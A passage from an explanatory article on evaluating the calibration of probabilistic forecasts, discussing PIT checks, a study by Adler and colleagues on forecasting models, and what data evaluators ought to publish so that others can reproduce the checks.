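Adler and colleagues also varied the type of distribution each model produced. Forecasts that used a normal distribution were consistently underconfident and usually the worst calibrated. Student t distributions, mixtures and directly predicted quantiles performed about equally well. Adler and colleagues suggest that the normal distribution isn't flexible enough.

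Heavy-tailed outcomes could produce this result, and a check on z² would miss it. In the earlier example of standard normal forecasts and rescaled Student t outcomes, z² averages exactly 1. But the 40% interval contains 47% of outcomes and the 80% interval contains 84%, so the percentile check shows underconfidence. The main results of both studies stop at the 10% and 90% quantiles, too close to the centre to show the excess of extreme outcomes, though both studies also include checks further out.

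Some models predict only a limited number of steps at once, so they make longer forecasts by treating their own predictions as data and continuing. Adler and colleagues found that these forecasts were consistently overconfident. The calibration error was smaller when a model predicted more steps at once, and generally smaller when it continued from many randomly drawn paths instead of from a separate path for each quantile.

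### What an evaluator should publish

Another analyst can repeat a PIT check only if the evaluator publishes the outcomes and enough of each forecast to calculate the PIT values. The table shows which checks each kind of forecast data allows.

| Published for each forecast | What another analyst can compute |
|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | z, but not r without assuming a shape |
| Quantiles from 10% to 90% | Coverage at those levels, but not how extreme an outcome beyond them was |
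| 50 simulated draws | Ranks, and midpoint values of r up to 2.33 in size |
| A formula with its parameters | u and r for every outcome |

The best choice is therefore the formula, or all the draws if no formula exists. Each forecast also needs its issue date and lead time, so that others can test for dependence and check each lead time separately.

Evaluators should also report how they treat ties. They should give any threshold below which values count as zero, and say whether it applies to both forecasts and observations. They should also state whether ranks use random draws or midpoints and, for random draws, include either the draws or the seed and code that produced them. In the drizzle example, these choices changed the lowest bar from 70% to 14% without any change in the weather model.

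For fitted models, other analysts need to know which data the forecaster used, how often the forecaster refitted the model, and whether the forecast allows for uncertainty about the parameters. They also need to know whether the training data included any of the outcomes, which is a real concern with general-purpose models. Adler and colleagues disclose that two of their five models, Moirai 2.0 and YingLong, had already been trained on the shopping data used in the test.

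The evaluator should describe any correction made before the check, such as removing an average bias or allowing for measurement error, and publish the results with and without it. The Canadian temperature forecasts had a sloped rank histogram before the bias correction and a nearly flat one afterwards, so a reader who saw only the second would not know that the forecasts as issued were too warm.
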